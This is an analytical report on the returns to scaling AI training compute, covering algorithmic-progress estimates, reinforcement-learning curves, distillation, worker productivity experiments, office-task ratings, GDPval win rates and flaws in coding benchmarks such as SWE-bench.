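These findings undermine attempts to divide credit between compute and methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had left out methods that change the slope of the scaling curve, because its data suggested their effect was negligible. But if a method helps more at larger scale, part of its benefit comes from the method and the compute together. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example in which capability is min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of methods and T is training compute. With A at 10 and T at 2, doubling A achieves nothing and doubling T quadruples capability. However, the paper also offers another reading of the data, which is that researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because companies were paying for large runs, and might have found different methods with less compute.

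The largest model in the experiments also had only 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The innovations tested stop in 2023, before reasoning models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. Methods that help only at larger scale can't easily explain that, but better data might.

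Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of data directly. They took one published model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. By their measure, six years of better text cut the compute needed 12-fold, and six years of better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year.

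Their low yearly figure is partly a result of the experiment's design. All the runs were small, the ten tests were easy, and the experiment left out post-training. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare for poorer text, and that better recipes helped mainly by stopping very large runs from breaking down. That benefit wouldn't show up in an experiment on small runs.

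The estimates range from 1.57-fold to 60-fold mostly because they measure different things. The highest figures include post-training and learning from other companies' models, and the lowest come from small pretraining runs. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who led the sixfold estimate, now guesses tenfold a year for all of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. The estimates at fixed compute are more relevant to the value of scale than the catch-up figures, but even they are consistent with compute having accounted for most of the progress or very little of it.

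### Returns to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a different curve from pretraining, because developers judge it by how many problems the model solves. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested models every hundred training steps on 1,000 problems kept out of training, and fitted an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

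R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of reinforcement learning compute, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and makes half its total gain after 10 units, with B equal to 1. Its success rate is 23.6% at 1 unit, 40% at 10, 56.4% at 100 and 59.6% at 1,000. The first two tenfold increases in compute each add about 16 points, and the third adds about three.

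Some changes to the training recipe raise the best performance a model can reach, while others only help it get there sooner. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), model size mattered most. A large model that activates only some of its parameters for each token surpassed an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Some of the benefit of a bigger pretraining run therefore appears later, because post-training needs less compute and works better.

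The ceiling is hard to predict. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond most researchers' budgets. Before then, a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling, fits about as well as a curve that levels off. In mathematics, predictions from either were reliable up to about twice the compute covered by the fitted data, and in coding they were less reliable. They are therefore a poor basis for planning a run ten times larger.

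Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that scaling up reinforcement learning brings low returns. He takes his figures from OpenAI's published charts of o1 and o3 on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes a 10,000-fold increase. The o3 results are roughly consistent with this, rising from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases. The same gain from 20% to 80% takes only a hundredfold increase in how long the model reasons.

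Ord concludes that the impressive early gains depended on post-training starting at a very low cost. If post-training starts at 1% of the cost of pretraining, a hundredfold increase makes the two equal, and a 10,000-fold increase makes post-training a hundred times as expensive as pretraining. He expects most further gains of this kind to come from longer reasoning, which users pay for with every answer.

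Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. The first objection is serious, because a percentage score on one competition can't exceed 100% and a different test could give a different exchange rate. Falling costs make longer reasoning more affordable, but they don't improve the return on reinforcement learning.

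### Longer reasoning in place of a larger run

A model that writes out its working can break a problem into easier steps, catch mistakes and try again. This can let a smaller model match a larger one that answers at once. The smaller model takes less compute to train but costs more to use. In MIRI's comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model cost more to run because it wrote many more tokens at a similar price per token.

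At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 20 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens uses as much compute as one with 100 billion parameters that writes 2,000. If the larger model needs fewer than 2,000 tokens, it uses less compute per answer, not counting training. tmychow expects developers to return to larger pretraining runs for this reason, as customers ask for long reasoning on more kinds of work. The larger model has no such advantage on a short email, which the small model can write without long reasoning.

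### Distillation and the hidden large run

In distillation, a large "teacher" model answers many prompts and the developer trains a smaller "student" model on the answers. A developer with full access to the teacher can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

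The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT. If the teacher took 100 units of compute to train, the first student took 103 in total, and each later student added only 3. Estimates of progress therefore depend on whether researchers count distilled models. Ho and colleagues leave out models known to be distilled, while MIRI includes them because followers can use existing models. Neither can classify every model correctly, since developers often don't disclose what they trained on.

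A commenter on *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* estimates that DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, two capable Chinese models of 2025, used 100 to 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. This estimate doesn't show that small runs would have been enough without large ones. Epoch AI notes that distillation makes it cheaper to reproduce capabilities that a larger model already has, but doesn't take a developer beyond them with the same compute. A small model may still be the right choice for processing a firm's invoices, even if it could only have been made by distilling a larger, expensive one.

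### Comparing models that differ only in size

The best way to isolate scale is to compare models of different sizes that one developer released at about the same time, with the same methods and data. The three Llama families that Ho and colleagues used come close to this:

| Family | Return to compute, k | Capability gained from ten times the compute | Implied yearly progress in methods |
|---|---|---|---|
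| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 | 5-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 4-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 20-fold |

A tenfold larger run within a family is worth between half and five-sixths of a year of frontier progress, which averages 0.55 a year. That is substantial, but if compute grows fivefold each year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. The low return in the newest family could mean that returns are diminishing, or it could be noise. Ho and colleagues could not explain it and trust that estimate less than the others. The return to compute matters a great deal for estimates of how much methods contributed, because progress not credited to compute is credited to everything else.

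Even models in the same family usually differ in more than size. A developer may train the small model on far more text per parameter, distil it from the larger one or give it less post-training. None of these Llama models had the reinforcement learning used to train today's reasoning models, so their slopes may not apply to those models. The capability score also averages over many tests, so it doesn't distinguish performance on routine tasks from performance on hard problems.

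Commercial model tiers are more recent and closer to what businesses buy, but their developers don't publish the training compute behind each tier. A comparison between tiers should at least use models from the same release period, with the same tools and the same allowance for reasoning. If the larger model still does better, the cause may be scale or extra post-training that the developer reserved for its most expensive product.

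## Do larger models make routine knowledge work faster or better?

Most experiments on AI in office work compare people who have a model with people who don't, so they can show that AI helps, but not whether a larger model would have helped more. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two experiments to test this. In both, he randomly assigned workers to one of 13 models or to a control group without AI, paid them for fast and good work, and had experienced professionals grade the results.

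### Translators

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, recruited 300 professional translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated six texts, for a total of 1,800 tasks. They translated the first without help, to measure their skill. For the other five, the control group again worked without help, and the rest used the model they had been assigned. The texts were short business, academic and literary passages that took about ten minutes each. Translators earned $10 for finishing all six, plus $2 for each text that three graders rated at least 6 out of 7 on average.

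Having a model cut translators' average time from 601 to 414 seconds, or by 31%. Among translators with a model, each tenfold increase in its training compute saved another 51 seconds, which Merali reports as 12.3% (p = 0.001, meaning chance alone would produce an effect this large about once in a thousand tries). Each tenfold increase also raised grades by a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale, or 0.18 standard deviations, and earnings per minute by 16.1%.

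The 12.3% figure comes from fitting a straight line to time measured in seconds. That trend can't continue for long, because at 51 seconds saved per tenfold increase, the translators would need no time at all after about eight increases. When Merali instead assumed that each tenfold increase cuts time by a constant percentage, the estimate was about 9%.

Small models supplied much of the benefit. Merali estimates that a model trained with about 10^23 operations would provide 55% of the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the largest model in the experiment, and one trained with 10^24 would provide 73%. The step from 10^24 operations to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by far the most expensive, therefore added about a quarter of the total gain.

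Slower translators gained more from larger models. Those who took longer than the median on the text they translated without AI saved about 90 seconds per tenfold increase in compute. The faster half saved about 21 seconds, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The gap may be partly because slower workers have more time to save. Still, a firm with fast, experienced staff should expect less than the average gain from a larger model.

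Language models are well suited to translation, and the 13 models spanned only a little over two orders of magnitude of compute. Merali also compared them by compute without adjusting for release date. Where the larger models were also newer, some of the benefit attributed to compute came from better methods.

### Consultants, analysts and managers

The follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), covered a broader range of office work. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers took part, mostly through the research platform Prolific, after passing a screening that about 90% of applicants failed. Each did a task from their own profession, such as evaluating vendor contracts, analysing a statistical test, or correcting a junior analyst's report against the documents it was supposed to summarise. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for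 work graded at least 2 out of 7, and $30 if the grade was 5 or more.

Workers with a model earned 81% more per minute before bonuses than workers without one, and their grades rose from 3.3 to 3.9. The average time fell by only about 2.4 minutes out of nearly 27, which could easily be chance. Pay per minute can rise much more than time falls because a few very fast workers raise the average a lot. If two people each take 30 minutes over a $15 task, they average 50 cents a minute. If one takes 10 minutes and the other 50, the average time is the same, but average pay per minute is 90 cents.

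For workers who had a model, Merali reports that a tenfold increase in training compute cut the time taken by 6.3%. (The underlying regression gives 5.9% less time, which is the same as 6.3% more speed.) Taking the headline figure at face value, a 60-minute task shrinks as follows:

| Training compute | Task time | Saved by the last tenfold increase | 95% range for task time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 min | – | – |
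| 10 | 56 min | 3.8 min | 50 to 63 min |
| 100 | 53 min | 3.5 min | 42 to 67 min |
| 1,000 | 49 min | 3.3 min | 35 to 71 min |

Each tenfold increase in compute saves almost as many minutes as the one before, but the minutes saved per added unit of compute fall about elevenfold each time.

The last column is more important because it includes the statistical uncertainty in the estimate, which rests on 316 workers and has a p-value of about 0.31. If compute had no effect, an experiment of this size would still show an effect at least this large about three times in ten. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the data are compatible with anything from a task that takes 35 minutes to one that takes longer than it did at the start. Estimates by profession are even noisier. For each tenfold increase in compute, data analysts and managers took about 9% less time and consultants took about 6%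 more, but none of these results is distinguishable from zero.

That uncertainty undermines the paper's most quotable finding, that 56% of the yearly gain came from compute and 44% from better methods. Merali first estimated that task time fell by about 8% for each year later a model was released. He then multiplied the compute effect by the growth in compute, about sixfold a year, and attributed the resulting 4.8 percentage points to compute and the remaining 3.5 to methods. Given the margin of error on the compute estimate, compute's share could be anywhere from below 0% to above 100%.

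The two estimates also cover different groups of people. The 8% trend includes the workers without AI, whom Merali counted as if they had a model from November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. Part of the trend is therefore the benefit of having any model. The compute estimate excludes those workers, so subtracting it from the trend doesn't isolate the effect of better methods.

Merali uses the 81% and the 8% to forecast that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% in a decade. His formula multiplies the gain on each task by the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%) and by labour's share of costs (57%). The same formula gives about 7.5% if it uses the fall in average time instead of the rise in average pay per minute.

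### Do users cap the gain in quality?

People did not produce better work when they used models trained with more compute, even though the models' own answers improved. For the tasks that needed only analysis and writing, Merali also had graders mark answers that the models had produced alone. Those grades rose by 0.51 points on the seven-point scale for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged above 6. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whichever model they had.

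People improved on a weak model's drafts, but when they worked with a strong model, the finished work was worse than what the model would have produced by itself. Merali concludes that users limit the gain from stronger models, because they can improve only drafts that are not much better than their own work, and they edit better drafts down towards their own standard.

The gap looks real. The estimated effect of compute on assisted work was −0.03 points per tenfold increase, with a 95% range from about −0.33 to +0.27. That range excludes the 0.51-point gain of the models working alone, but just includes the translators' gain of a quarter of a point. Users clearly gained less than the models did alone, although the experiment can't rule out a small gain.

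It is harder to establish whether people spoiled good drafts, because the argument rests on average grades. Anyone with one of the strongest models could have submitted its answer unedited and probably earned the $15 bonus. Perhaps they couldn't tell that the answer was better than their own, or perhaps they never received an answer that good. A worker who pastes in half of the instructions gets a worse draft to start with, and a larger model can't fully make up for what is missing. Comparing each person's chat with the work they submitted would help separate these explanations.

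The translators' grades rose with compute even though a person produced every final text, which is a problem for any general rule about human limits. This may be because a translator can check each sentence against the original, while a manager comparing two plausible investment reports has no such reference. If so, the cap depends on how easily the user can recognise better work.

How much a larger model improves quality also depends on how a firm organises the work. A firm that lets staff rewrite everything may see no improvement, but it may get most of the improvement if it sends out the model's draft after quickly checking the facts. This limit comes from the workplace, not from returns to training, but it lowers what a firm should pay for a better model until the firm changes how people use it.

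#### Tasks that need other software

AI helped far less on tasks that involved other software, such as building a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it, or pulling figures from several reports of more than 100 pages. It raised earnings, including bonuses, by only $0.34 a minute on these tasks, compared with $1.58 on analysis and writing. Merali gave participants only a text-only chat window, so they still did the clicking and copying themselves.

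He thinks the results suggest that model progress also helps less with such work, because task time fell by 4.8% a year on those tasks and by 10.7% on the others. After adjusting for the workers' backgrounds, however, both declines are about 10% a year. The effect of compute was also no smaller on the software tasks, at roughly 7% per tenfold increase, although it was again indistinguishable from zero. The experiment is good evidence that a chat window is a poor way to get help with a spreadsheet, but it provides little evidence about whether larger models are better at operating one.

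Current models can operate software directly, and their scores on such work are still rising quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1%. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found a smaller gain on its own version of the benchmark, from 60% to 69%. Neither comparison isolates the effect of training compute, because the two models also differ in methods and in training aimed at professional software.

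### Thousands of tasks without a human editor

If people limit what they get from a good model, it helps to know how often its work is usable without changes. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 ratings of answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The answers covered more than 6,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation.

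The researchers first had GPT-4 pick out the tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, which narrowed 18,786 tasks to 11,768. GPT-5 then wrote self-contained examples of each task, each about 150 words long, and checked that a model could complete them with text alone. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation confirmed that an example was realistic and rated five models' answers to it on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers did not tell them that the answers came from AI.

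A rating of 7 means that a manager would accept the answer without edits, 8 means that it matches an average worker's, and 9 means that it is better than an average worker's. Across all models and tasks, 60.0% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8 and 27.0% scored 9. The share scoring at least 7 was 63.9% for office and administrative tasks, 55.6% for business and financial tasks and 49.8% for legal tasks.

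These figures don't mean that AI can do 60% of office work, because the selection removed tasks that GPT-4 classified as unsuitable and the examples supplied every fact the model needed. An employee may spend most of a morning finding out which discount a customer was promised and ten minutes writing the letter, but this survey tests only the writing. Models also couldn't open files or ask questions, and their answers were limited to 700 words.

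On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate at the minimum standard rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. At all task lengths, success rose by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points a year, and the failure rate was on course to halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years. But the models produced answers that were usable without edits at least 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less.

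Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 at the minimum standard. They treat this range as an upper bound because it assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. They give reasons to doubt that it will, including the rising cost of larger training runs.

#### A flat curve and a fast doubling time

Longer tasks were only a little harder for the models. When the time a person would need rose tenfold, the success rate fell by about 6.6 percentage points from its average of 60%. If ten times as many hours meant ten times as many independent steps, success would drop from 60% to 0.6^10, or less than 1%, so working hours in this survey clearly don't measure the number of steps. A model that reads 150 words and writes at most 700 may have a similar amount of work to do whether the task would take a person an hour or a day.

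The flat curve also produces a dramatic statistic. Mertens and colleagues fitted the formula

log-odds of success = a + 0.411·R − 0.308·log₁₀(T)

where R is the model's release date in years, T is the time a person would need, and the log-odds are the logarithm of successes divided by failures. One year of progress adds 0.411. A longer task cancels that out when log₁₀(T) has risen by 0.411/0.308, or about 1.33, which means a task about 22 times longer. At a fixed success rate, the length of task therefore doubles every 2.7 months.

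Yet on a task of fixed length, that same year of progress raises the success rate by only about ten percentage points. Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so a small improvement at every length greatly increases the length of task that models can complete at a given success rate. The researchers therefore prefer to measure the speed of progress by the change in success rates. That measure also suits a firm that processes the same kinds of documents every week, because its tasks stay about the same length.

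#### Larger models compared with newer ones

The survey included many models of different sizes and dates, so Mertens and colleagues could estimate the effect of size while holding release period constant, and the reverse. They called a model large if it had more than 100 billion parameters, and new if it came out in 2025. Their published coefficients imply these success rates at the minimum standard:

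| Time a person would need | Small, before 2025 | Large, before 2025 | Small, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 60% | 69% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 55% | 63% | 62% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 55% | 58% |
| 40 hours | 45% | 49% | 54% |

Choosing a large model over a small one from the same period adds about nine points on a ten-minute task and about four on a task that takes a full working week. Being newer helps about equally at every task length. The pattern also holds at the two stricter quality standards, and the decline in large models' advantage as tasks get longer is statistically significant at all three.

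This is evidence that larger models still help people who answer short routine queries, and by a worthwhile amount. Cheaper models also catch up quickly, since a small model from 2025 did about as well on one-hour tasks as a large one from the year or two before.

The comparison is weaker evidence about training compute than it seems, because a parameter count leaves out how much text went into training. Newer models often come from bigger training runs as well as better methods, so some of the benefit of compute shows up in the results for newer models. Developers don't publish the size of many commercial models, so some of the "large" and "small" labels are estimates.

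Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks require a model to combine many smaller skills, and that extra training on combining them may matter more than size. The 700-word limit could also have hidden some of the large models' advantage on bigger assignments, although 84% of answers stayed below 600 words. In laboratory tests where models carry out long chains of dependent steps, however, larger models gain most on the longest chains.

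### GDPval and the ceiling on a win rate

The ratings by Mertens and colleagues cover text answers from models released up to August 2025. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark has more recent results, and its tasks require finished documents, spreadsheets and slides. It has 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public, from 44 occupations (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*). A professional needs seven hours on average to complete one, and some take weeks (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*), so many are longer than the routine tasks considered here. Graders compare a model's work with a human expert's, and the headline score is usually the share of comparisons the model wins or ties.

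Arora reports that GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% in December 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5. The share of comparisons that the models lost therefore fell from 29% to 17% and then to 15%. The smaller last drop could mean that progress on office work was slowing, or only that scores were nearing the measure's upper limit.

Patwardhan and colleagues argue that a win rate has no upper limit, because OpenAI can replace the human baseline with a stronger model's work. Until someone does, win rates against the human baseline cannot exceed 100%, and two models can both come close to that limit even when one is clearly better.

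Artificial Analysis's version of the benchmark, GDPval-AA, gives an idea of how much a win rate can hide. Models do the tasks with web browsing and the ability to run commands on a computer, as Artificial Analysis explains, and other AI models now judge pairs of results. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a competitor who is d points ahead should win a share of

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

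In June 2026, Artificial Analysis set human work at 1000 points and rated GPT-5.5 at 1531, Claude Opus 4.8 at 1638 and Claude Fable 5 at 1818. Under the rating formula, the models should beat human work 95.5%, 97.5% and 99.1% of the time, respectively. Those rates span less than four percentage points, but Fable 5 should beat GPT-5.5 about 84% of the time in a direct comparison.

The 95.5% for GPT-5.5 is also well above the 84.9% that OpenAI reported, which counts ties as well as wins. Using different judges and software can evidently change the score by more than the gap between two model generations.

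Elo ratings have no upper limit, so a model's rating can keep rising after its work has stopped becoming more useful. Pairwise preferences show which result judges consider better, but not whether the difference saves anyone time or prevents a mistake. For example, if two models reconcile a set of accounts correctly but one lays out the summary more attractively, judges may prefer that version nine times out of ten. That would put the model nearly 400 Elo points ahead, even though the bookkeeper could have used either version.

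File format may affect how often a model wins. The news site The Decoder (2025) noticed that in OpenAI's original results, Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files and 45% on Excel files but only 14% on plain text. GPT-5 won 36% on Excel files and 22% on plain text. OpenAI did not explain the pattern. Plain-text tasks may have been harder, or polished slides may have impressed the graders.

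#### Do the more expensive tiers do better?

Several developers sell a family of models at different prices, and some of their results are public:

| Test | Cheaper tier | More expensive tier |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, wins or ties | GPT-5.4: 83.0% | GPT-5.4 Pro: 82.0% |
| GDPval, wins or ties | GPT-5.5: 84.9% | GPT-5.5 Pro: 82.3% |
| GDPval-AA, March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 1633 | Claude Opus 4.6: 1606 |
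| GDPval-AA v2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8: 1638 | Claude Fable 5: 1818 |
| AA-Briefcase | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 1811 | Claude Opus 5.5: 1796 |

The cheaper model did better in four of the five pairs, but the differences are small. Sonnet 4.6's 27-point lead over Opus 4.6 on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard means that judges should prefer Sonnet's work about 54% of the time. Pro models may differ from the standard versions mainly in how long they reason, so the OpenAI pairs are a weak test of the effect of training.

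Fable 5, the first public model in a new class above Opus, is the exception. Its 180-point lead over Opus 4.8 means judges should prefer its work about 74% of the time. Opus has since overtaken it, and Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first on the newer GDPval-AA v2.1, with 1866 points.

AA-Briefcase tests projects that would take weeks, with many linked tasks and thousands of files. Artificial Analysis rates Claude Fable 5.2 at 1781 on this benchmark, below both Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, even though Fable came out two months later. The margins of error are about ±10 points, so Sonnet's lead over Opus could be noise, but its lead over Fable probably isn't. A more expensive tier can perform clearly better when it first appears, but a cheaper model can match it on office work within months. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of the cheaper models' improvement comes from distillation.

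A drop in score between generations can be hard to interpret, as GPT-6 Astra shows. OpenAI's table of professional benchmarks for Astra has no GDPval score. In Artificial Analysis's run of GDPval-AA v2, Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, at two and a half times the price per token. On AA-Briefcase it scored about 90 points above Sol, with better analysis but worse presentation. Astra also stopped sooner on the GDPval tasks, averaging 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Its lower rating may therefore come from doing less work before submitting a result, which a developer can change without a larger training run.

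## Do larger models still improve everyday coding?

Most programming consists of fixing bugs, adding small features and writing tests. Letting customers download an invoice as a PDF, for example, might take an afternoon and require changes to three files. Building a whole system, or moving one to another programming language, takes far longer. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark of these larger projects, which allows up to 20 hours per task and includes rewriting the version-control program git in another language. A model could fail at rewriting git and still fix nearly every bug a small firm runs into.

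Automated checks of finished programs were often wrong, even though coding ought to be easier to measure than office work because a computer can run the program and check the result. In 2026 OpenAI gave up on two widely used benchmarks of everyday coding.

### A projection from 2023

CSET's projection that coding pass rates would rise only slowly with training budgets was based on a very narrow test. In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) took a curve from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report showing how success on programming exercises rose with training compute, and converted compute into dollars by assuming that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train. The curve covered only 23 exercises, all from the third-easiest of six difficulty levels in the HumanEval collection. It put GPT-4's pass rate at about 74%, while a public leaderboard gave 67%, perhaps because the leaderboard covered the whole collection.

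By November 2023, a month before Lohn's paper came out, a system built on GPT-4 had set a HumanEval record of 94.4%, beating the projection for a trillion-dollar model. Lohn calculated that matching this score through scaling alone would have cost over a quadrillion dollars.

The projection was therefore a poor guide to the coding help programmers would soon have, as Lohn recognised. It's hard to tell whether he was right about scaling with fixed methods, since later models differ from GPT-4 in method as well as size. Short exercises also leave out much of a programmer's job, such as finding which of several hundred files contains the bug.

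### SWE-bench and its false ceiling

SWE-bench, released in 2023, came closer to everyday work. Its problems are real bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code as it was before a human fixed it, and must write its own fix. The fix must pass tests, hidden from the model, that the original code failed, and it must not break anything that already worked.

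Some of these problems were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and in August 2024 published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In July 2025, GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on it and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 65.8%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek*. Kimi K2 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters. By November, K2 Thinking had reached 71.3%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*. Both Kimi models have a trillion parameters and use 32 billion at a time, so a bigger model doesn't explain the 5.5-point gain. K2 Thinking reasons at length and makes more use of tools.

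Progress at the top then slowed, with the record rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. That month, OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its engineers had audited 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 tries, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests looked for a function named `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem description, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail because it had chosen another name. Other tests checked for extra fixes that the description did not request.

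A simple formula shows what such faults do to a score. If b is the share of broken problems, p is a model's success rate on the sound ones and q its success rate on the broken ones, then

score = (1 − b)·p + b·q

The audit found about 82 broken problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass any of them (q = 0), a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% would then mean that success on the sound problems rose from 90% to 97%, cutting failures by more than two-thirds. Measured against a ceiling of 100%, failures fell by only about a quarter.

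But models did pass some of the broken problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. If the model that scored 80.9% also solved 31 broken problems and the model that scored 74.9% solved none, both would have solved about 89% or 90% of the sound problems. The two scores could therefore reflect a large improvement in programming ability or none.

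GPT-5.2 could pass problems like these because its training data contained some of the answers. The benchmark's projects are public, and AI developers train on public code. While working on a problem from Django, a popular web framework, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter called `edit_only` from the project's release notes. The tests required this parameter, but the problem description didn't mention it. To check how common this was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem in some cases. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash, a small Google model, did so when given only the problem's ID number.

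Leaks can also distort comparisons between large and small models. Huang and colleagues found that larger models learn rare material that smaller ones miss. A larger model might therefore do better on a leaked benchmark partly because it has memorized more of the answers, such as bug fixes that appear only a few times in its training data. OpenAI did not test this, and the example of Gemini 3 Flash suggests that small models also memorize a lot.

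#### The replacement had the same trouble

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This 57-point rise makes it unlikely that the six-point rise on the earlier benchmark reflected a general stall in coding ability.

Yet OpenAI withdrew this recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the Pro tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 to be broken. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks.

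If correct solutions failed on every broken task, no model could have scored much above 70%. Models scored 80.3%, so they must have been passing many of the broken tasks. The engineers found that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks had tests that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI also found some leaked answers, though fewer than in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's faults could raise or lower scores, and their overall effect could differ between models.

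Small differences on it are therefore hard to trust. Morph, a vendor of coding tools, lists published scores in which Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with only 27 billion parameters, leads GPT-5.4 by 61.7% to 57.7%. The small model may now write better fixes than a recent flagship, or it may only have passed more of the faulty tasks. The newest closed models have no scores there.

### Does the gap between tiers widen on harder tasks?

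Artificial Analysis now measures coding by averaging scores on three newer benchmarks, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. In one of them, Terminal-Bench, models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, much as a programmer does when installing software or tracing a fault. Terminal-Bench has had several versions, so the same models can be compared on easier and harder tasks.

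Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, and the best models have nearly mastered it. Version 4.0, from August 2026, has 66 harder tasks and allows up to eight hours for each attempt. Many of the new tasks are specialised jobs in science, security or hardware, so version 4.0 is further from everyday coding than version 2.1.

The table below compares model tiers that came out within two weeks of each other. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores come from OpenAI, as reported in R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), and from Terminal-Bench's leaderboard. The 3.0 scores come from Terminal-Bench, and the 4.0 scores come from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, where all five models ran at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning.

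| Stronger and weaker tier | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | 88.8% and 84.3% | – | 37.3% and 17.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | 88.8% and 82.5% | 34.4% and 20.8% | 37.3% and 21.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 | 83.1% and 78.9% | 33.8% and 21.1% | 44.5% and 23.6% |

The gaps grow from 4–6 points on version 2.1 to 16–21 points on version 4.0. Sol and Luna are the cleanest comparison, because OpenAI released them on the same day and both ran in the same software. Choosing Sol over Luna prevents four or five failures per 100 easier tasks and 20 per 100 harder ones. If a programmer needs half an hour to clear up each failure, that saves a little over two hours per 100 easier tasks and ten hours per 100 harder ones.

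Part of this widening may come from the ceiling on scores, so a fairer comparison uses the odds of success (successes divided by failures). Sol's odds are about 1.5 times Luna's on version 2.1 and 2.8 times on version 4.0, so the gap still grows. But if 8% of the tasks in version 2.1 were broken and no model could pass them, Sol's odds on the remaining tasks would already be 2.5 times Luna's, and little widening would be left to explain. The top score that R&D World lists is 91.9%, just under the 92% maximum this would allow. The stronger tier might then have about the same relative advantage at every level of difficulty, but programmers would barely notice it on work that both tiers nearly always complete.

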